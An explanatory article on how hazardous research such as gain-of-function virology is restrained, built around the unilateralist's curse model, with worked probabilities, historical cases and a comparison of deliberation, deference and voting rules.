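# Restraining hazardous research: collective bans and targeted controls

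## What hazardous research is and who can restrain it

Hazardous research is research that could seriously harm people who take no part in it. Most of it has a good purpose, such as developing a vaccine or detecting the next epidemic earlier. Restraining it requires deciding which experiments to prohibit or allow only under conditions, and who has the authority to make those decisions. Most of the practical experience with restricting research comes from the life sciences, but nuclear physics and proposals to cool the planet artificially have raised the same problem.

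In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. They must decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help others develop defences but could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

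No one in the story wants to do harm, but the majority can't enforce its judgment because any member can disclose the secret alone and the others can't stop them. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can undertake or block an initiative whatever the others think. They use a formal model to argue that such situations carry a "unilateralist's curse", meaning that when each of several well-meaning actors can start something alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful things start too often.

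The original proposal described a vaccine project, so a funder would have had little reason to refuse it. When the hazard emerged later, only the people in the laboratory knew about it.

### Accident, misuse and published knowledge

Laboratory accidents are common and mostly small. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues) analysed 250 reports from 2000 to 2024, which document 712 human cases of infection acquired in a laboratory. The true number is presumably higher, since this counts only reported cases. Canada is one of the few countries with a dedicated surveillance system, and its law requires licensed laboratories to report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year, when there were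 1,052 active licences. The incidents affected 132 people. One led to a confirmed infection and two more to suspected infections. Human factors, such as cutting corners or losing concentration, played a part in 62% of the incidents.

Figures like these cannot be used to estimate how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic. Nearly two-thirds of the agents in the Canadian incidents belonged to the lowest risk class that the country regulates. But the figures do show that trained people regularly make mistakes, so the danger depends heavily on which agent they are handling. Accidents also happen away from the bench, and the World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), lists field sampling, packing, transport and storage among the settings.

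Deliberate misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, and such people exist. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) point to the anthrax spores mailed to American news outlets and politicians in 2001, the Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of salad bars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to release anthrax. These cases are good evidence that willing attackers exist, but all three involved bacteria long known to science, so they are much weaker evidence that attackers work from newly published experiments.

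Published knowledge is itself dangerous because nobody can take it back. In 2001 an Australian laboratory trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice reported that it had made mousepox virus more virulent, even in immune animals. A year later another team assembled poliovirus from its chemical components, raising the worry that someone could build a pathogen from its genetic sequence alone. A third team reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. All three projects had legitimate aims. Critics said that full publication gave would-be terrorists instructions, while defenders thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the danger.

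The same thing has happened outside biology. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and printed it, because they believed that secrecy let a security elite control nuclear policy. Locks and safety cabinets do not protect against harm from published information.

### Dual use, gain of function, biosafety and biosecurity

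Biosafety is protection against accidents. It uses containment, equipment and working habits, such as sealing tubes well, to keep people from unintended exposure and pathogens from escaping. Biosecurity is protection against theft or deliberate misuse of organisms, data, equipment and skills, through measures such as locking the freezer. WHO and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) define both terms in much the same way.

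Dual-use research is research with a peaceful purpose whose results someone could use to cause harm. This definition covers nearly everything, since, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out, a car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can kill. This breadth led to a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), which grew out of a 2004 report by the US National Research Council and covers life-sciences research that people could readily misuse to do serious harm.

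People still disagree about which research the narrower definition covers. WHO emphasizes ease of misuse, counting research that someone could misapply with little or no modification. The bioethicist Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reserves the term for work whose misuse would have exceptionally grave consequences, so an experiment could meet one standard but not the other. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had worked on the policy since its early days, concluded that the definition was reasonably precise but that people still could not agree on what it covered, because applying it always requires judging risks and benefits.

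Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, is any research that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is uncontroversial. Selgelid uses the term only for the disputed part, which makes pathogens more dangerous by helping them spread or by making the disease worse. His usage follows a controversy that began in 2011, when two laboratories reported strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could evolve in nature into one that spreads between people.

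Before the ferret experiments, the argument over dual-use research had mostly been about bioterrorism. The experiments added the possibility that the virus might escape, which changed who could help. A journal can still act after an experiment is over if the danger lies in the published details, but anyone who wants to avoid the risk from the virus itself altogether has to act before the experiment begins.

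### Who can stop a project, and at what stage

Harm can arise at any point in a project, so WHO wants safeguards at every stage: when researchers conceive the work, apply for funding, run the experiments, and publish, and when others apply the findings. Different people have the power to say no at each stage.

The scientist is the first person who can restrain hazardous research, and after an unexpected result may be the only one who knows there is anything to stop. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that the fission of uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. But he assumed, correctly, that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence could protect the world only as long as they also kept quiet. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom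 and colleagues, set off the British bomb project.

A research institution can refuse to house an experiment, require changes, or stop the work partway through. It can observe the work closely, but its approval may not persuade outsiders. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory ran one of the ferret studies, could reply to his critics that the work had passed the required institutional biosafety review, but some still thought it belonged in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that local biosafety committees are equipped to judge dual-use questions.

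Funders can act early, when refusing a project is least disruptive, and can attach conditions to a grant for as long as the funding lasts. They have no such power over people who don't need their money. Research also takes place in companies, non-profits and do-it-yourself laboratories, and another funder may support a project that one declines.

Suppliers can refuse to provide the organism a laboratory needs, or the DNA from which to build it. In the United States, a federal programme monitors the possession, use and transfer of listed dangerous agents and toxins. The poliovirus experiment showed that monitoring organisms alone has limits, since the team did not start from a natural virus.

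Journals receive papers after the experiments are over, too late to prevent an accident during the work. Editors can still withhold details. After researchers described a new strain of the botulism bacterium whose toxin the existing antitoxin did not neutralise, the journal published the paper without the toxin's sequence so that countermeasures could come first. A decade earlier, a group of scientific journals had agreed to screen papers for results that lend themselves to misuse. But WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that many editors voluntarily review manuscripts for these risks while others do not. Journals also cannot control what people disclose at conferences.

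A state can intervene at any stage, and its laws apply to people over whom funders have no control. Canada's licensing system, for example, covers private companies and do-it-yourself biologists as well as universities and hospitals. But a state's laws apply only within its borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every scientist defers only to national law, the unilateralist situation recurs among countries, and the country that judges a project most favorably is the most likely to allow it.

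That leaves agreements between states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical ones. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, a binding measure to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. All four deal with weapons, so they give little guidance on what to do with an alarming result from research like that of the imagined HIV researchers, who were trying to make a vaccine.

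Almost everyone on this list can stop a project, but very few can stop a line of research, because the work can move to another laboratory, funder or country.

### How many actors, and how much research

Restraints on research differ in how many actors they bind and in how much research they cover. These vary separately, but people who argue about a "ban" often confuse them. A broad prohibition forbids a whole class of research without weighing each project. A targeted control applies to particular experiments, materials or publications and leaves the rest of the field free. Either can bind a single funder or the whole world, and either can be temporary, as with a moratorium, which halts research for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

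The bird flu controversy led influenza researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium on experiments like the ferret studies from January 2012 to February 2013. The moratorium extended across the research community, and no single employer or government had imposed it, but it did not cover other influenza research. In 2014 the US government introduced a pause that was narrow in both who it restrained and what research it covered. It paused only its own funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

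The American policy of July 2026 covers far more research. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that includes biological agents of every kind. But the prohibition is a condition of funding, so calling it a national ban overstates whom it binds. The U.S. Government notes in the policy that stopping all such research by American institutions would require further legislation. It strongly encourages institutions that receive no federal funds to adopt equivalent oversight, but does not require them to.

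The distinction matters because a restraint can fail by covering too little research or by binding too few actors, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. A longer list of forbidden experiments will not stop a laboratory that the rule does not bind. More signatories will not help if the rule omits the dangerous experiment, as almost any rule written in advance would have missed the mousepox result. Wider coverage also blocks useful work, including work on vaccines and treatments, while binding more actors takes negotiation and requires each of them to give up some freedom to act on its own judgment.

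When any one of several actors can start hazardous research alone, the most optimistic of them is the most likely to do so, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A rule that leaves out that actor may therefore prevent nothing. A rule that binds them all can still forbid very little, since a group can decide together to allow nearly everything. Anyone designing a restraint therefore has to decide separately how many actors it must bind to prevent the harm and how much research it must cover to catch the dangerous experiments without halting the useful ones.

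## Why well-meaning researchers together take too many risks

Suppose several researchers could each run the same risky experiment, and each will run it only if she thinks the world would be better off for it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this situation with a simple mathematical model. The experiment has a true value to everyone, V*, which is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V*, so each researcher estimates it. Her estimate equals V* plus a random error, and she goes ahead if it is above zero. The experiment happens if at least one researcher goes ahead, and its effect is the same whoever runs it.

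When V* is negative, a researcher goes ahead only if her error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If V* is −1, for instance, the error must exceed 1. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each researcher then holds back with probability F(−V*) and mistakenly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*).

The harmful experiment stays undone only if all of them hold back. With N researchers whose errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) to the power N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is what remains:

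1 − F(−V*)^N

As the number of researchers, N, grows, the chance that someone will mistakenly start the experiment approaches certainty. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves this with one exception. If no error could be large enough to make the experiment look good, nobody will start it, however many researchers there are.

### How fast the risk grows

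Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The harm from an experiment with V* = −1 is then about the size of a typical error. The table applies the formula to that experiment and to one with V* = +1, which is as good as the first is harmful. The last column shows the average value per experiment if half of those that come up are harmful and half are good.

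| Researchers able to act | Harmful experiment goes ahead | Good experiment goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 82% | almost 100% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.02 |

The chance of a mistaken start is just under 50% with four researchers and passes 50% with five, although Bostrom and colleagues write that four are enough to pass it.

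Each researcher is equally cautious in every row, misjudging the harmful experiment about one time in six. Adding researchers does some good at first, because a lone researcher would also miss the good experiment one time in six, whereas among four or five somebody will almost certainly run it. Beyond that, more researchers add almost no benefit from good experiments, while the losses from harmful ones keep growing.

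On the same assumptions, five researchers acting freely do better than one if more than about 73% of the experiments are good. The share is presumably higher than that in most ordinary research, so the model is a poor argument for making scientists in general ask permission. It is a stronger argument in fields where a sizable fraction of proposals would do harm, or where the harms would be much larger than the benefits.

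In this model, researchers rarely start an experiment whose harm is large compared with their errors in estimating it. With V* = −3 and the same errors, the chance that at least one of twenty researchers starts the experiment is less than 3%. But if their errors are also three times as large, the chance returns to 97%, with three times the damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to the paper, thinks that rare disasters combine large harms with large errors in this way. There is little data on them, so estimates depend heavily on the model used and people reach very different views. He gives gain-of-function research on influenza as an example.

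### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

Economists know a version of this problem from auctions, where it is called the "winner's curse". Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid very probably above it. He traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. The engineers noticed that the sites their company won tended to hold disappointing amounts of oil, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025). The company won only where it had bid the most, which meant the places where its own geologists had been especially optimistic.

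When any one researcher can act alone, the highest estimate of the work's value decides the outcome, as it does in an auction. But a bidder is trying to profit and bears the loss herself if she overpays, while a researcher who overestimates the value is trying to benefit everyone, and the loss falls on everyone.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is a classic argument for trusting groups. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the group's judgement becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. That seems to contradict the table, where larger groups do worse.

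Both results are correct because they concern different members of the same group. Errors cancel in the average, but the highest estimate moves further from the truth as more people join. With the bell curve above, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. If five researchers assess the experiment with V* = −1, a majority will wrongly favour it only 3.1% of the time, and the average of their estimates will be above zero only 1.3% of the time, but at least one researcher will favour it 57.8% of the time. Pooling their estimates would nearly always lead them to reject the experiment, but each researcher acts without consulting the others.

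The researchers all mean well and want the same thing. They differ only in their estimates, so making them more conscientious would not change the figures. Selfishness is a separate problem, in which a researcher's interests differ from everyone else's.

This can happen even if researchers are not optimists. Their errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but the person who acts is whoever overestimates most. If researchers do tend to be optimistic about their own field, the problem is worse, but then even a lone researcher would start too many harmful projects. General pessimism helps only while the group is small. If every researcher underestimated the experiment's value by half a unit, a group of five would start the harmful experiment 29% of the time instead of 58%, but a group of twenty would still start it 75% of the time.

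### When any one actor can block

Now suppose that all five people must approve an experiment before it can go ahead. If the experiment is good, with V* = +1, each person wrongly refuses with probability 15.9%, so the chance that at least one refuses is again 57.8%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes this as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic person now decides. But a harmful experiment, with V* = −1, goes ahead only if all five wrongly approve it, which happens about one time in 10,000.

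Bostrom and colleagues count cases where one party can block a joint action as part of the unilateralist's curse. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council is an imperfect example, as they partly acknowledge, because some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about what would be best for the world.

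*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a decision rule by how many of a group's members must approve, and these rules are the two ends of that scale. Harmful proposals get through too easily if one approval is enough, and good ones fail too often if everyone must approve. A majority rule lies between them, and with five independent members it makes either mistake 3.1% of the time in the example above.

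Research often suffers from both problems at once. A single project may need approval from the scientist, her institution and a funder. If all three judged independently and as accurately as the people in the model, at least one would reject a good project 40% of the time. But a line of research can go ahead if all three approve it at just one laboratory, anywhere. A country that adds more approvals can therefore lose good projects while a harmful one goes ahead abroad.

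### Shared errors and unequal access

The formula is right only if researchers' errors are independent, and they probably are not. People in one field read the same papers and often rely on the same animal experiments. In the extreme case where all of them make exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken start stays at 15.9% however many researchers there are.

Partial overlap in researchers' errors reduces the risk less than one might expect. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one researcher starts the harmful experiment is 41% in a group of five and 65% in a group of twenty, compared with 58% and 97% if the errors are independent. The risk still rises with every researcher who joins.

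Shared errors also make the group's opinion less useful. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a limit for majority votes, showing that when the correlation between voters is 0.1, even a thousand of them are worth no more than about ten independent ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all fourteen would be wrong together once in twenty million cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 66. So when experts tend to make the same mistakes, a lone dissenter is less likely to start something harmful, but the others' agreement is also weaker evidence that she is wrong.

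Access is rarely equal either. N counts only the people who could do the work, who may be far fewer than those who have thought of it. If twenty groups have the idea but only four have a suitable laboratory, the relevant figure in the table is 49.9%. That figure will rise if cheaper equipment lets more groups do the work.

Researchers who could run an experiment also differ in how carefully they judge it. Suppose four researchers make errors half as large as those in the table and a fifth makes errors twice as large. The harmful experiment then goes ahead 37% of the time, and the careless researcher alone would have started it 31% of the time. Improving the judgement of the most careful researchers does very little in such a group.

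A simple count can also mislead because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, some people cannot undertake a project because they once decided it was a bad idea and never developed the skills. Those who can undertake it therefore tend to be more optimistic about it. If this raises their estimates by half a unit on average, at least one in a group of five will start the harmful experiment 84% of the time.

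### Work that others can undo or catch

The problem is milder when someone can reverse the decision, but it remains. Undoing a mistake takes resources, and harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake. People who disagree may also spend their time undoing each other's work.

Sometimes it hardly matters who is the most optimistic. Armstrong imagines a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. She competes with many others doing the same, so the model seems to imply that she should be cautious. Armstrong thinks she should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later tests are designed to find side effects, and stopping the drug at the first sign of trouble would waste them.

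Armstrong's counterexample is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s could do little to detect or regulate pollution, so nobody could catch the designer's mistake, and the results were disastrous. He concludes that people should worry about the curse mainly where society has not already put protection in place. He singles out rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

That is a fair limit on the argument, but it applies only when the harm would come after later tests. Those tests protect patients from a bad molecule because patients receive it only afterward, but they cannot protect anyone from a virus that escapes during the first experiment or from instructions that are already in print.

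### Actors who know of one another

Perhaps the model's most doubtful assumption is that researchers don't think about each other. A thoughtful researcher would notice that her decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead. In that case, the others have presumably all judged the experiment harmful, which is a strong reason to doubt her own estimate.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning. A researcher can't conclude that she should never act. If everyone reasoned that way, they would all hold back whatever their own estimates were, so the others' inaction would tell her nothing and she would again have only her own judgement to go on. There is a stable solution, in which each researcher holds back when her own evidence is unfavourable and goes ahead only some of the time when it is favourable.

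The essay considers fifteen researchers who could each write a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Each has evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. In the stable solution, a researcher whose evidence favours the paper writes it with a probability of only about 15%. Those figures imply that a harmful paper appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone whose evidence favours the paper writes it. But a beneficial paper goes unwritten 18% of the time in the stable solution. A majority vote would get either decision wrong less than 2% of the time.

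Careful reasoning greatly reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this kind of reasoning. One difficulty is that it typically requires estimating how many others could act, and people who are keeping a dangerous discovery to themselves are hard to count.

The evidence from auctions is mixed. According to the excerpt in Fortune, economists could prove that rational bidders would avoid the winner's curse, yet it happened in oil leases and elsewhere. The LessWrong essay cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms in federal auctions behaved impressively rationally. Firms that bid often can compare what they paid with what they got and adjust, but someone deciding whether to publish one alarming result has no such record to learn from.

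Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the question more directly in *It Only Takes One*, with eight experiments on 1,518 people. Participants had the same goal but different information, and any one of several people could make a risky event happen. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others had members of the public play economic games. People often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they acted too often.

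Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high, as might be true of a handful of specialised laboratories. But fear of blame is a poor substitute for thinking about what others know, and it seems to help most where N is small and the curse is weakest anyway. Scenarios and games also differ from a real laboratory, where a career may depend on publishing first.

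### Recognising a unilateralist situation

These points suggest some questions to ask about a real case:

- Could one person, laboratory or state start the work, or block it, whatever the others decided?
- How many others could have done the same, and did any of them consider it and hold back?
- Did they want the same outcome and disagree mainly about the consequences?
- Did they form their judgements separately?
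- Would the harm arrive before anyone could undo the work?
- Would an existing institution have caught the mistake?

If nobody could act alone, the case is not a unilateralist situation. The other answers show how closely it resembles the model. It is often hard to find out whether anyone held back, because people who decide against an experiment seldom announce it. Lewis and colleagues open with a team that synthesised and published the genome of horsepox, and say only that other researchers "might have refrained". Bostrom and colleagues offer three historical cases, none of which passes every test.

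Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example of a bad outcome is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting and a touch of home. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could reverse what he had done. But the paper gives no evidence that others had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, and perhaps nobody else had bothered. Austin also seems to have been thinking at least partly of his own enjoyment, so the case shows the danger of irreversible harm by one person better than it shows the unilateralist's curse.

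The hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* fits the model better in this respect, because others had clearly held back. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had each decided not to reveal it. The magazine's staff accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but they thought the benefits outweighed that risk. However, a government that keeps a weapon secret is probably protecting its own advantage as well as the world, so the silence of the four governments can't be counted as four independent judgements that publication would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the decision to publish was wrong, but a case can fit the model even if the person who acted was right.

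Rotblat's decision to share what he knew about uranium fission is the closest of the three to the dilemma a researcher faces today. He could act alone, he was worried about humanity, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that other physicists had also decided to keep quiet. However, the war that changed his mind affected all of them at once, so their judgements were hardly independent. The model also assumes that a project's value does not depend on who undertakes it, but Rotblat acted only because he thought a German bomb would be worse than a British one. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

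## Who should decide, and how far to defer

For a researcher who realises that she could start a dangerous project on her own, Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule they call the principle of conformity. Under it, anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of starting or blocking the project alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse".

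"Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how the project will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone in such situations follows it, the curse should no longer cause too many or too few projects to start. The principle does not specify how to achieve this, and it neither forbids acting alone nor requires anyone to agree with the majority. It also applies to vetoes, so a committee member who could block a good proposal alone should hesitate for the same reason as a scientist who could start a bad one.

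Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. People can share what they know and try to agree (collective deliberation). Each person can lower her estimate to allow for the curse (the meta-rationality model). Or she can keep her opinion and let someone else decide (moral deference). Which is feasible depends mostly on whether the people involved can find one another and talk safely.

### Sharing the evidence

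The natural first step is for researchers to discuss what they know. In the last section's example, pooling five researchers' estimates cut the chance of starting the harmful experiment from 57.8% to 1.3%. But researchers can pool their evidence only if they know who the others are, have time to talk, and can reveal what they know without causing the harm they fear.

The HIV scientists meet these conditions among themselves, since they all already know the secret, but not with other laboratories, because consulting widely about whether to disclose a finding can itself disclose it. If they asked a rival whether it had also found a way to make HIV airborne, the rival would learn that a way exists.

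Talking may not produce agreement either. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have the same prior beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge. But real people start from different beliefs, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate known to everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile after a full briefing and a long discussion.

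Outside criticism still helps when organisations cannot agree. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have minds, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each misjudge a difficult proposal 10% of the time. If each acts on its own judgement, all ten avoid a harmful step only about 35% of the time. If internal and external critics reduce each organisation's error rate to 3%, that rises to about 74%.

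The 3% error rate is an assumption. Even at that rate, a harmful step happens about one time in four, because each organisation decides for itself. If the ten instead kept their original error rate but took a vote, and their errors were independent, a majority would back the harmful step about once in 7,000 votes (computed). So a researcher who asks colleagues for comments and then decides alone gets only a small part of the benefit of deciding with them.

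### Adjusting one's own estimate

A researcher who cannot talk to the others who could run her experiment can still take their judgment into account. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else valued it less. Similarly, the researcher can ask what her experiment would be worth if all the others had judged it less favourably than she does.

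Suppose that the true values of experiments follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors do the same. A lone researcher whose estimate is 1 should expect a true value of only 0.5, because half of a high estimate is, on average, a lucky error. Now suppose that three other people could run the experiment and that all of them arrived at lower estimates. She should then weight each possible true value, v, in proportion to

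P(v) × f(1 − v) × F(1 − v)^3

Here P(v) is how common experiments of value v are, f(1 − v) is the likelihood of the error she must have made, and F(1 − v) is the probability that any given one of the others made a lower estimate than hers. The average value under these weights is almost exactly zero. In a group of four, an estimate of 1 is therefore the break-even point, and she should go ahead only if hers is higher.

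On these assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four. If four researchers all use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them starts the harmful experiment with V* = −1 is 8.8% (computed), compared with 49.9% if each acts whenever her estimate is above zero.

This approach needs no communication, but the researcher must know roughly how many others could act, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and how common good and bad experiments are. The others must also use the same threshold. If one of the four ignores it and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a mistaken start rises from 8.8% to 21.5% (computed). If disasters are more common than a bell curve implies, as Armstrong thinks likely in some fields, a threshold of 1 is probably too low.

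The value of a real project can seldom be expressed as a single number, as Bostrom and colleagues note, but anyone can use a rougher version of the method. The essay on digital minds suggests considering whether other people have already had the idea and, if so, why none of them acted on it. It also suggests starting later than seems best, since whoever acts first has probably acted too early. A scientist can do both without telling anyone what she has found.

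### Deferring in action

Bostrom and colleagues sum up moral deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher who defers still believes the experiment is a good idea and can argue for it, but she lets someone else decide whether it happens.

The person she defers to need not be wiser than she is. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person able to run the experiment decides for everybody. Nobody would accept such a silly rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. But it removes the curse, because the outcome depends on one estimate instead of the highest of several.

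They then offer more plausible rules. One is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. This suits fields that already have a respected procedure, such as the journals' agreement to screen papers. Where no procedure exists, people can create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. Another rule is for those able to do the work to vote and abide by the majority's decision.

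Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot communicate imagine a vote and go ahead only if most of those able to do the work would favour it. But a researcher who knows only her own estimate of the work's value will predict that most others agree with her, so she will act as she would have without the rule. The imagined vote helps only if she knows something about the others' views, for instance from what they have published or from their decision not to run the same experiment. Bostrom and colleagues accept a version of this limit when they write that the rule restrains optimists who realise that they are optimists.

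A scientist who believes a vote is wrong may still have reason to obey it. If she is a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, she can treat deference as a moral duty. Otherwise, she can treat it as a practical guide to doing what is best. In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, which says that a person should accept an authority if she will act better by following it than by following her own reasoning. Deferring to the group can pass that test even when she is as good a judge as anyone in it, because her own judgement changes the outcome only when she is the outlier.

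### What each rule prevents and what it costs

The table compares the rules on the same two experiments as before, one with V* = −1 and one with V* = +1. All the figures come from the model with independent errors. The last column again assumes that half the experiments are harmful and half are good. A perfect judge would score 0.50.

| Rule | Harmful experiment goes ahead | Good experiment goes ahead | Average value |
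|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, each acting alone | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| One appointed decider | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Four researchers, each with a threshold of 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% | 0.42 |
| Majority of five | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| Five researchers pooling their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

For five researchers the best threshold rises to about 1.13, and the results are much the same as for four: about 8% and 95%.

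Appointing a single decider prevents most of the harm but loses about one good experiment in six. A majority vote prevents more harm and loses only about three good experiments in a hundred, compared with letting everyone act alone. The vote is worth having unless more than about 95% of proposed experiments are good. The share is probably that high in much ordinary research, and voting also takes time, which the model does not include. The comparison therefore supports voting on the few experiments that somebody has reason to fear, but gives little support for voting on everything.

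The ranking also depends on who decides. If an appointed expert's errors were half as large as everyone else's, she would start the harmful experiment 2.3% of the time and the good one 97.7% of the time, slightly better than the majority of five. Voting makes up for mediocre individual judgement, so a field that can identify an unusually good judge may not need a vote. But people seldom agree on who the best judge is, and if a group picks badly, it has no other votes to offset that person's errors.

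If the voters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five wrongly approves the harmful experiment about 11% of the time instead of 3.1%. That is still far below the 41% when each of the same five can act alone.

Majority voting has a further weakness when the possible harm is very large, because each vote counts equally however much the voter thinks is at stake. Suppose that three people put the value of an experiment at +0.2 and two put it at −5. The majority approves it, although the average estimate is −1.88. Bostrom and colleagues consider it an advantage that a majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, which outliers cannot distort. This helps when the outliers are mistaken, but ignoring them could be disastrous if they are the only people who have spotted how a virus might escape, so voters should at least hear their reasons before voting.

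### Who gets a vote

The simplest option is to give a vote to everyone who could do the work. Bostrom and colleagues see one practical advantage in this, since such people are often easy to identify. But this rule gives no vote to people who could have developed the skills and chose not to because they thought the work was a bad idea.

Voting cancels random errors, but it cannot correct an optimism that all the voters share. If the people with the necessary skills overestimate the experiment's value by half a unit on average, a majority of five wrongly approves the harmful experiment 17.5% of the time (computed), compared with 3.1% for unbiased voters. The appointed decider in the table would do slightly better.

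Armstrong describes something similar in the dispute over influenza research, where researchers challenged by critics tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by scientists with closely aligned priorities. He thinks those methods work well for ordinary research problems but sees no reason to expect them to work for rare catastrophes. A group made up of the people who want to do the work can follow a fair procedure and still get the wrong answer.

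Fairness is another reason for a larger electorate. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could start a project that would affect millions of others. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of those millions think it would do more harm than good. It seems wrong for two people to outvote millions. Another option is to give a vote to everyone with enough expertise to judge the matter, whether or not they could do the work themselves.

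Outsiders included in the decision may not know what they are voting on. If the question is whether to publish a way of making HIV airborne, nobody can brief the public on the details without publishing them. The 2013 paper suggests that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret and had to decide whether to release it in a world where few people knew it. That question is coherent, but the experts would be answering it themselves, with the same optimism that led them into the field. A better compromise might be a small panel that includes people from outside the field and hears the evidence in confidence. It would represent the public only indirectly, but it would keep the secret and would not depend on the experts' guesses about what others would say.

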